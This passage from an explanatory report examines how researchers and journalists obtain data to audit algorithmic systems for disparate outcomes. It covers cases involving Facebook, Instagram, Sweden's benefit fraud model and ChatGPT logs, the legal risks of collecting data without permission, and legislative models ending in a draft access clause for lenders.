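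Even a single number can sometimes pose a real privacy risk. Ashby, in *White v The Information Commissioner [2026]*, describes a request to a Welsh respite care service for the number of its users who lived in one county. The service answered "five or less" because an exact figure might have helped someone identify them. A researcher who receives such an answer can ask for a figure covering a larger area or a longer period. Under UK freedom of information law, releasing a record to one person counts as releasing it to the public. An authority may therefore be right to refuse a request for records that it could safely show a research team in a secure environment.

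In the UK, a requester can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner and then go to a tribunal. A researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch took all three steps to seek the benefits department's data protection impact assessments of its AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*. In the US, requesters appeal to the agency and can then sue. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an appeal to the Environmental Protection Agency. The digital rights group EFF (2026) sued the agency that runs Medicare for records about a programme that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care. Such assessments and manuals rarely need to contain personal data, so a privacy objection to releasing them deserves more suspicion than one to releasing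 patients' records.

When a private company refuses a researcher's request for data, the researcher usually has nowhere to appeal. The GDPR lets people complain about the use of their own data, but it gives researchers no right to complain when a company won't share data about others. Researchers can try to persuade the company, look for another holder of the data, or ask volunteers to share their own records.

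### NYU's Ad Observatory

Facebook did not publish full information on ad targeting, so researchers at New York University (NYU) used volunteers to find out which groups of people saw which political ads on the site. Their browser extension, Ad Observer, copied the ads that volunteers saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown each one.

Facebook objected before the extension launched in 2020 and sent a formal letter that October. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021) reported that Facebook threatened "additional enforcement action" unless the team stopped using the extension or changed how it collected data. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) argued the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, writing that the extension collected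 usernames, ads, links to user profiles and the targeting explanations, including data about people who had never installed it. He wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

That order turned out not to require the ban. Two days later Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". He noted that Facebook had since acknowledged that its suggestion otherwise was inaccurate, and he hoped it wasn't using privacy as a pretext. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2021), senators asked Facebook to name the sections of the order that had compelled it to act. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton computer scientist, read the order as requiring Facebook to police its own data sharing, but not as stopping users from telling a third party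 what they saw. Facebook was relying instead on its terms of service, which it writes and can change.

It is less clear whose privacy the extension threatened. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. According to Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, the extension collected ads and targeting details but no personal posts or information about friends. Volunteers could choose to add demographic information about themselves. Mozilla had an interest in defending its recommendation, but the code was public, so others could check what the extension collected. Facebook later told the news site Protocol that the people who had not consented were advertisers. An individual who buys a political ad has some interest in privacy, though everyone who sees the ad can already see who placed it.

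Facebook still had reason to be wary, because a dishonest extension could copy a volunteer's entire feed and Facebook can't inspect every update to every extension. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argues that the company was right on the core issue and handled it badly. But advertising is Facebook's main business. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* draws on years of discussions with Facebook employees about such projects, and concludes that the company also considers how research might affect its reputation and finances.

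Facebook had offered the team targeting data on ads from the 2020 election, to analyse on Facebook's own research platform. Clark called this dataset more comprehensive than the volunteers' data, and it probably was. It would have avoided the bias of a volunteer sample and let the team study targeting without collecting anything from browsers. But it included only ads that Facebook had classified as political, so the team could not have used it to find political ads that Facebook had missed. The researchers would also have had to trust that the dataset was complete, and only a month later the press revealed that Facebook had left half its US users out of its link-sharing data. Ideally, the team would have had both datasets and used the volunteers' ads to check Facebook's data.

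### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit that later requested Google's search data, also relied on a browser add-on. Over 14 months from March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed the add-on, which sent the posts in their Instagram feeds to a database. AlgorithmWatch used the data to see which pictures and videos Instagram prioritized. It concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people with posts without text. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied both claims.

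In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service, which ban automated data collection. It also said the add-on violated the GDPR by collecting pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing what Instagram had shown them, and that its server deleted data about other people as soon as it arrived.

The GDPR argument had some merit. Collecting data and deleting it both count as processing, so the project needed a legal basis even for data it kept only for a moment. A legitimate interest in research might well have been enough, given how little the project kept, but that was for a data protection regulator or a court to decide, not Facebook. A safer add-on would have analysed each picture on the volunteer's computer and sent only the result, such as whether the picture contained text. However, nobody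 could then have checked later whether the software had classified the pictures correctly.

No regulator or court decided the question, because AlgorithmWatch closed the project on 13 July and deleted its data, though media partners kept anonymised versions. Facebook had warned of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the issue. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat and said it could not risk going to court against a company valued at a trillion dollars. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue and had repeatedly sought ways for the project to continue without violating users' privacy.

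Both accounts could be sincere, since a large company's request to meet about legal breaches is frightening even without any mention of a lawsuit. Facebook had a legitimate interest in protecting the people in the pictures and a commercial interest in avoiding unflattering findings about its ranking. It could have protected those people and still allowed scrutiny of its ranking by counting how often Instagram showed each type of post to followers of an agreed list of accounts. Those totals would have answered AlgorithmWatch's question without anyone's private pictures leaving the company.

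### Sweden's benefit fraud model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency gave a different reason for secrecy. It used machine learning to decide which parents to investigate for wrongly claiming an allowance for staying home with a sick child. In October 2021 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for information about the risk-scoring software, and the agency refused. Over the next three years the newsroom sent dozens of requests and went to court twice, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), which worked with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

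The agency would not say how many people the model had flagged or whether it had trained the model on random samples. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency said fraudsters could use this information to avoid detection. The reporters then asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too.

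ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded in a 2018 report that the model failed to treat people equally. The reporters used freedom of information law to request the data behind that report, and ISF released data that the agency had refused to share. Amnesty International notes that this was possible only because ISF had already requested the data.

The file covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. It also recorded whether investigators found a mistake in the claim, so the reporters could compare errors, which they had not been able to do in Rotterdam. They found these ratios between groups:

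| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection without having made a mistake | Share of selected people who had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The case is clearest for women. The model selected them more often than men, and those selections were less often correct. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. That sample was fairly small, and if a fifth of its members had made mistakes, the margin of error on the difference between women and men would be about 5 percentage points. For the other groups the measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS. People with a foreign background were much more likely to face a needless investigation, but investigations of that group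 also found mistakes more often. The risk of a needless investigation was low for everyone, since the model selected only about 0.5% of 977,730 applicants.

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but answered that being selected more often is not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. But an investigation is intrusive and can delay payments, so it may harm a person even if the investigator finds nothing. The 2017 data also passed the agency's own fairness test. A group fails the first stage of that test only if its share of those selected is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have selected about 3.5 women for every man and still passed that stage.

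Preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to withhold some information, such as the model's input variables, because applicants might change what they report. It doesn't explain withholding results by sex or country of birth, which applicants can't change to avoid a check. The agency had publicly rejected ISF's conclusions, so it also had an interest in avoiding criticism. Privacy mattered too, because the records were about parents of sick children. ISF limited the privacy risk by supplying five versions of the file, each with one demographic characteristic. Nobody could link the versions, so the reporters couldn't check whether the model treated women with a foreign background worst of all. A secure environment would have allowed that comparison without making the combined records public.

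The Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 and cited the journalists' work in its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The welfare agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The investigation may therefore have helped end the model's use, but researchers still have no records from after 2017.

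### OpenAI's objection to sharing ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI resisted giving 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were its opponents in a copyright lawsuit. Although the request didn't come from researchers, OpenAI's response is a recent and unusually detailed privacy objection by the operator of a deployed AI system. OpenAI (2025) cited the proportionality requirement in Rule 26 of the US rules on civil lawsuits. Under that rule, the judge weighs the need for evidence against the burden of providing it, and private conversations can still be handed over. In another copyright case, Anthropic had voluntarily offered a sample of five million records from its own users.

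The people at risk were ChatGPT users with no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from their conversations would still leave private facts about their finances or immigration status. This is a strong point, because revealing a conversation can embarrass or endanger someone even when a stranger can't immediately tell whose it is. OpenAI added that the same court had protected the Times's own ChatGPT conversations from disclosure.

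As part of its search-only alternative, OpenAI also proposed using software to label the type of each conversation that the search didn't pick out, and sharing those labels but not the text. This would have exposed far fewer people. It would also have suited OpenAI as a defendant, because a search for matching runs of words can miss close paraphrases, and the plaintiffs could not have read the other conversations to look for them.

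Something like OpenAI's proposal could work well for a study of disparate outcomes, such as whether ChatGPT suggests lower salaries to women than to men. Software could extract the few facts the study needs from each relevant conversation. The researchers could then read a random sample in a secure environment to check the software's accuracy, and take away only averages. They would probably need thousands of relevant conversations rather than millions. The news organisations needed a much larger sample because copying was so rare. They estimated that 20,000 random conversations would contain at most about one example.

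After losing, OpenAI complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. It also says that de-identification was intended to remove "other private information" as well as identifying details. In December 2025, however, OpenAI argued that the process was not designed to remove such information. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the company changed the process in between.

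### The legal risks of going ahead without permission

Researchers who collect data after a refusal face three main kinds of legal risk, and having a good cause doesn't remove any of them.

The most common risk comes from terms of service. A company can close the accounts of researchers who break its terms, as Facebook did, or sue them for breach of contract. Facebook also closed the account of a lead engineer on the NYU project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*. EFF called Facebook's claims about the enforceability of its terms "legally indefensible", but researchers shouldn't rely on that view in every case. The data company hiQ won an important ruling on its right to scrape public LinkedIn profiles, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

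Computer-misuse law can bring criminal penalties. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination, and a federal court held that merely breaking the sites' terms would not violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people don't break it by misusing information they are entitled to access. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. A browser extension that reads a page already open on a volunteer's screen is arguably different from a company that logs in from its own computers. Still, a formal letter telling researchers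 to stop raises the risk, and they should get legal advice before they collect anything more.

EU law requires member states to criminalise bypassing a security measure without permission, at least in cases that aren't minor, though the details differ between countries. The UK's Computer Misuse Act was written without a public-interest defence. In either place, breaking into a lender's server to prove discrimination would carry much more legal risk than asking volunteers to download their own files.

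Data protection law applies to researchers as soon as they decide to collect personal data, because they then become controllers. In the EU they need a legal basis for processing the data of everyone in the records, not only the volunteers. They also need adequate security and, for high-risk projects, an impact assessment, and they have to tell people about the collection unless an exception applies. Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more. National exemptions for journalism and research may relax some of these duties.

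A university or newsroom that plans to go ahead should settle who will pay for a legal defence before it recruits volunteers. It should also decide what to do with the data if it receives a letter threatening legal action. Deleting the data may better protect privacy, but in the US a person who expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. Collecting less data from the start makes it easier both to protect privacy and to preserve evidence.

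## Writing access to outcome data into law

Facebook could end the Ad Observatory and Instagram projects because no law obliged it to let them continue. The lender in the running example can also refuse a researcher who meets every privacy rule. Legislators could require companies to give access, and so could anyone drafting a contract with them, such as a city buying scoring software.

### What a drafter has to decide

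Restricting access to university staff would shut out journalists, who measured the gaps in COMPAS and in Sweden's fraud model. The restriction is cautious, since universities have lawyers and security staff, and a regulator can bar a university that misuses records. Companies worry more about letting the wrong people in. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published on a technology industry association's blog, warns that hostile states could get past the vetting, and that researchers may hold other datasets that could undo pseudonymisation. Both risks depend on what the researcher receives, so a law could let anyone request totals and reserve coded rows for accredited people, including journalists, who work in a secure environment.

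A law can select systems by size or by the type of decision they make. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act selects by size, so it does not cover ordinary lenders. The AI Act's high-risk list selects by type of decision, which suits research on disparate outcomes better, but a law that used this approach would make very small operators pay for figures too imprecise to use. The earlier sample-size calculation helps to set a minimum size. Detecting the lender's 6-point gap takes about 6,000 applications, so a lender that decides 2,000 a year could supply enough data in three years, while one that decides 200 would need thirty.

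The law can require fixed datasets or allow tailored requests. Project DISCO prefers to start with defined, aggregated datasets, which companies can supply quickly and with less risk to users. But researchers can use a fixed dataset to answer only the questions its designers foresaw. The US mortgage file, for example, leaves out the credit scores that researchers need to interpret a gap in outcomes.

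Someone also has to rule on requests. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, compared the options in *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025). Companies could accredit researchers themselves, with a regulator stepping in only when companies break the rules. This would cost little to administer, but disputes would be harder to resolve. An independent intermediary could vet researchers, mediate and open up more sensitive data, but would cost much more. Ofcom concluded that no single model would meet every need.

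Project DISCO warns that careless researchers could file many tailored requests at little cost to themselves, which companies would then have to pay for. Charging researchers the full cost would deter frivolous requests, but it would also deter most charities and freelance journalists. A levy on operators, based on how many decisions they make, would spread the cost and give no company a reason to make a particular project expensive.

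Deadlines must allow time to prepare data safely. The EU's 15-day limit, which Project DISCO calls unrealistic, applies to objections, not to supplying the data. Researchers have more reason to complain, because only platforms can ask for mediation. A fairer law would make operators give written reasons for an objection and let either side appeal.

A contract can settle many of these points without a new law. A hospital buying a sepsis model could insist on the right to share the model's scores with researchers and to publish results without the vendor's approval. But such terms bind only the parties and can't authorise a disclosure that privacy law forbids.

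### The UK's unused power

The UK government can create an access scheme but has not yet done so. Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets it make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying "online safety matters". The power has been fully in force since 20 August 2025. The section leaves nearly every choice open, including who qualifies, what the grounds for a decision are, and whether researchers, companies or both pay fees. Ofcom or a new body could run the scheme. Enforcement could include inspections, fines and criminal offences.

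Under the Act, the regulations can't require a company to break data protection law, but anyone deciding whether a disclosure would break it must take the new duty to disclose into account. A company therefore couldn't argue that it lacks a legal basis for disclosing the data, because the regulations supply one.

Ministers must consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, companies and researchers before making regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set. In a written answer of 30 March 2026, published by Parallel Parliament as *Internet* (2026), a minister said the government had not yet published a consultation. In September, Boutopoulou (2026) still described the consultation as "forthcoming" in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

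Boutopoulou and colleagues wrote the final report of the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an independent group set up by the publicly funded programme Smart Data Research UK. In the taskforce's interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), Orben, Dommett and colleagues had complained of "little visible progress". They gave the example of Born in Bradford, a long-running health study whose researchers can ask children how long they spend online but can't find out what they see there.

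The final report appeared on 9 September 2026 and recommends three routes, as Gardener (2026) summarises in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*:

- clearer guidance for researchers who scrape public web pages
- a more standardised way for people to donate their own data
- a statutory intermediary to accredit researchers and manage secure access

Boutopoulou explains that guidance and donations could improve soon, while the intermediary would take longer because the government has to settle its funding, governance and technical design. The order is sensible, but they won't reveal what a platform showed to people who didn't donate their data, so a study of disparate outcomes would usually have to wait for the intermediary.

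Even a complete scheme would cover only services regulated by the Online Safety Act, such as social networks and search engines, and not a lender's decisions. It is also doubtful whether showing women fewer job ads counts as an online safety matter, because the Act is mainly about illegal content and harm to children. A researcher studying discrimination would need either regulations that define online safety matters broadly or a separate law.

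### US federal bills and the retreat from disparate impact

The research group ISD lists several bills in Congress that would give outside researchers access to platform data. The best known is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties have reintroduced, according to Boutopoulou. Under the 2023 version, researchers at universities and non-profits would apply to the National Science Foundation. If the foundation approved a project, the platform would have to supply the data under privacy conditions set by the Federal Trade Commission. The bill would also protect researchers from being sued for collecting public data, provided they do so responsibly. It covers social media, so it would not give researchers access to a bank's data.

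Meanwhile the federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, which gives many operators a reason to measure gaps between groups. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began removing disparate impact from its fair lending rules that November, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules on disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

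An executive order can't repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so job applicants can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws. The federal government is less likely to ask whether operators looked for a gap, but a gap they find and record could still help a plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might well advise an operator not to look for one.

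One answer is to protect honest measurement from use in court. US credit law does this for lenders that test themselves and correct what they find, but only when the test creates new information, as a visit by a mystery shopper does. It doesn't protect a comparison of approval rates in existing loan files. Extending the protection would encourage more lenders to check their own lending, but it would deny people with good claims the evidence they need. A duty to publish avoids this trade-off, because a lender can't reduce its legal risk by choosing not to check.

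### New York City's published ratios

New York City has tried such a duty for hiring software. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using a tool, as Langley (2026) explains in *NYC Local Law 144*.

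The summary gives each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. For tools that produce a score, the audit uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers report these figures by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Candidates lose very little privacy because no outsider sees their records.

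These ratios can hide disparities, though. If the lender's approval rates were covered by this law, its summary would show 54% / 60% = 0.90, which is above the four-fifths mark, even though the 6-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Suppose ten employers contribute equal numbers of men and women. Nine select 50% of each, and the tenth selects 50% of men and 30% of women. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96.

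Local Law 144 audits also don't compare older applicants with younger ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

The larger problem is that few employers publish anything. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* reports a more systematic search, in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or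 is ignoring the law.

The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). They also criticised how the department handled complaints and how little it did when nobody had complained. The department agreed to most of the 13 recommendations (Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

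Fines range from $500 to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the penalties could be substantial if the city imposed them. A simple fix would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool and why it considers any other tool exempt. Anyone could then see which employers had not filed a declaration, and the department could check the exemptions. The city's experience is a reason not to rely on ratios alone, but it is stronger evidence against self-assessment and weak enforcement than against publishing figures. US mortgage lenders have published far more detailed data for decades, under a law that leaves them much less room to decide whether they are covered.

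### Leaving access to regulators

Some would avoid the privacy problem by letting only public authorities see the records. Article 77 of the EU's AI Act takes this approach. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems if they need it for their work. If the documentation doesn't show whether a system has infringed someone's rights, they can ask the authority that supervises AI products to organise a test of the system.

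This power has applied since 2 August 2026, but there is little to request yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties to document credit scoring, hiring and similar systems until 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old scoring model could therefore have no such documents for years.

Regulators have clear advantages because they can compel answers, fewer people see the records, and officials face penalties for leaks. In Finland, an equality body successfully challenged Svea Ekonomi's discriminatory scoring method.

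Regulators' limited capacity is a weakness. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner has called for regulators to develop stronger technical skills and powers because company assurances don't establish that safeguards work. Legal powers can also lead to long disputes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*, reports that Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's requests for detailed content moderation figures.

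A more serious concern is that a regulator independent of the company is often not independent of the government. The US retreat from disparate impact shows how quickly agencies can stop looking even though their statutory powers stay the same. A regulator may also be reluctant to examine a public agency's system or to reveal that it missed something. Researchers outside government can keep examining these systems when regulators do not.

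The two approaches work best together. Journalists could test Sweden's benefit fraud model only because an inspectorate had already collected the data. A law could let regulators place the records they collect in a secure environment for accredited researchers.

The models compare as follows:

| Model | Who gets access | Which systems | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Very large platforms | Non-public data for one project | National regulator |
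| UK, 2025 power | Independent researchers, once regulations define them | Services under the Online Safety Act | Not yet specified | Ofcom or another body |
| US bill, 2023 version | Researchers at universities and non-profits | Large social media platforms | Data for approved projects | National Science Foundation |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Everyone | Some hiring and promotion tools | Selection rates and ratios | Employers judge whether they are covered |
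| EU, AI Act Article 77 | Rights authorities | High-risk AI systems | Documents, possibly a test | Public authorities |

None of these would give an outside researcher the lender's records.

### Protecting researchers who act in good faith

One proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that shields researchers from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Such a rule might have allowed AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project to continue. Boutopoulou reports that the taskforce wants clearer guidance on scraping first and a statutory safe harbour later. The taskforce also recommends a legal defence fund, since small organisations lack the lawyers that large universities have.

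Critics of a safe harbour can point to Aleksandr Kogan, who could also have described his Facebook quiz as research. A safe harbour should therefore depend on what people do rather than on their job title or stated motive. It could require researchers to register a plan, collect no more than they need, protect bystanders, and never sell data or pass it on. Kogan's project would have failed several of these conditions. The safe harbour should block claims under terms of service and computer-misuse law but leave data protection law in place, so that people in the records could still complain.

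A safe harbour also has to stop companies from closing researchers' accounts, or a platform could end a study without going to court. Platforms would still need a way to block software that endangers users, perhaps by asking a regulator for an urgent ruling. The proposal does almost nothing for the lending example, because there is no public page where researchers could collect loan decisions.

### A duty to keep auditable logs

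Researchers can only analyse records that have been kept. From December 2027 the AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. At the example lender, six months of logs would cover about 10,000 applications, enough to detect a 6-point gap in approvals. Six months would be too short for comparing errors, because researchers have to wait two years to learn who defaulted.

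A better duty would require the operator to log the score, the cutoff, the software version, any human override and the final decision, and to keep the log until the outcome is known. The operator would also have to deposit daily fingerprints of the log with a regulator.

Privacy advocates may object that this forces companies to keep sensitive records for longer, when the GDPR requires them to keep less. This is a serious concern for a chatbot or a social network, whose logs could reveal what someone reads, fears or believes. To reduce that risk, a platform could log a small random sample of what it showed people and store only the fields an audit needs. The extra risk is smaller for loans because lenders already keep files on their borrowers. The main addition would be records of refused applicants, which lenders could store under codes, with the key held elsewhere. Storage would also cost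 lenders little, since a year of the example lender's log would take up about 20 megabytes at 1,000 characters per application.

### An intermediary that links outcomes to demographic data

Logs still won't contain ethnic origin if the lender never recorded it. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, noted in *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government* (2024) that linking existing datasets avoids new data collection but requires technical infrastructure. A trusted intermediary could provide that infrastructure and divide the work between two teams. The first would receive names and addresses from the lender, match them to a source of self-reported ethnicity, and replace them with codes. The second would combine the coded ethnicity data with the lender's decisions without seeing any names. Researchers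 would analyse the linked data in a secure environment, and the lender would never learn anyone's ethnicity.

Opponents fear that the intermediary would end up holding a register of minorities. The use of census tables to round up Japanese Americans shows why a promise of confidentiality may not reassure these opponents, and a later government could change the law that created the intermediary. The best protection is to keep no permanent register. The intermediary would link records separately for each approved project and destroy the links when the project ends. This doesn't protect the source dataset, which exists either way, and some communities may still reasonably refuse to have their answers used. The law should require consultation with those communities and let individuals opt out.

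Linking can also bias the result. Suppose the intermediary matches 90% of applicants in every category except group B's refused applicants, of whom it matches 80%, perhaps because they move house more often. Group B's approval rate would then appear to be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1{,}080}{0.9 \times 1{,}080 + 0.8 \times 920} = \frac{972}{1{,}708} \approx 56.9\%$$

and the gap would shrink from 6 points to 3.1. Overall match rates would hardly reveal the problem, at 90% for approved applicants and 89% for refused ones. The intermediary should therefore also report match rates by district, so that researchers can check places where most residents belong to group B.

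This proposal would do the most of the three for research on ethnic disparities, but it would also be the hardest to build. Ofcom warned that even an intermediary for online platforms would face significant costs and data protection challenges, and it was unclear whether any existing authority had the skills needed. A pilot with one type of loan would be a sensible start.

### A model clause for lenders

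The following clause combines these choices. Its numbers are starting points for debate.

1. **Scope.** This clause applies to any lender that uses software to score or rank applicants and decides at least 2,000 applications a year.
2. **Records.** For each application, the lender keeps the month, loan type, income band, debt band, score, cutoff, software version, any override and the result, including withdrawal. It keeps these for three years and adds whether the borrower repaid. Each day it deposits a fingerprint of the new entries with the regulator.
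3. **Public figures.** Each year the lender publishes how many people it approved and refused and how many withdrew, by loan type, sex and age band. It may merge small groups or add noise if it explains how.
4. **Requests.** Any independent researcher, including a journalist, may ask the regulator for access to coded records. The researcher must explain the question and why published figures can't answer it.
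5. **Ethnic origin.** If the study needs ethnic origin, an independent intermediary links it to the records. The intermediary does not give it to the lender, and deletes the links when the study ends.
6. **Decision.** The regulator decides within 40 working days and gives reasons. If it is late, the researcher may go straight to a tribunal. Either side may appeal.
7. **Objections.** The lender may object that it doesn't hold the data or that access would create a serious security risk, and must propose an alternative. A trade secret may justify stricter conditions but not a refusal.
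8. **Use.** Researchers work in a secure environment and remove only checked results. Nobody may use the records to make a decision about a person in them.
9. **Publication.** The lender gets 14 days to point out errors before publication, but cannot prevent it.
10. **Costs and penalties.** A levy on lenders pays for the scheme. The regulator may fine lenders that withhold or alter records and researchers who misuse them.

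Under this clause, the researcher who heard group B's complaint would ask the regulator to have the intermediary add group membership to one year of decisions. The researcher might first receive only a small table of approvals, refusals and withdrawals by group and loan type. If the approval rates matched within each loan type, the researcher could then ask why group B applies for large loans more often. If they differed, the researcher would have good grounds to request the coded rows.
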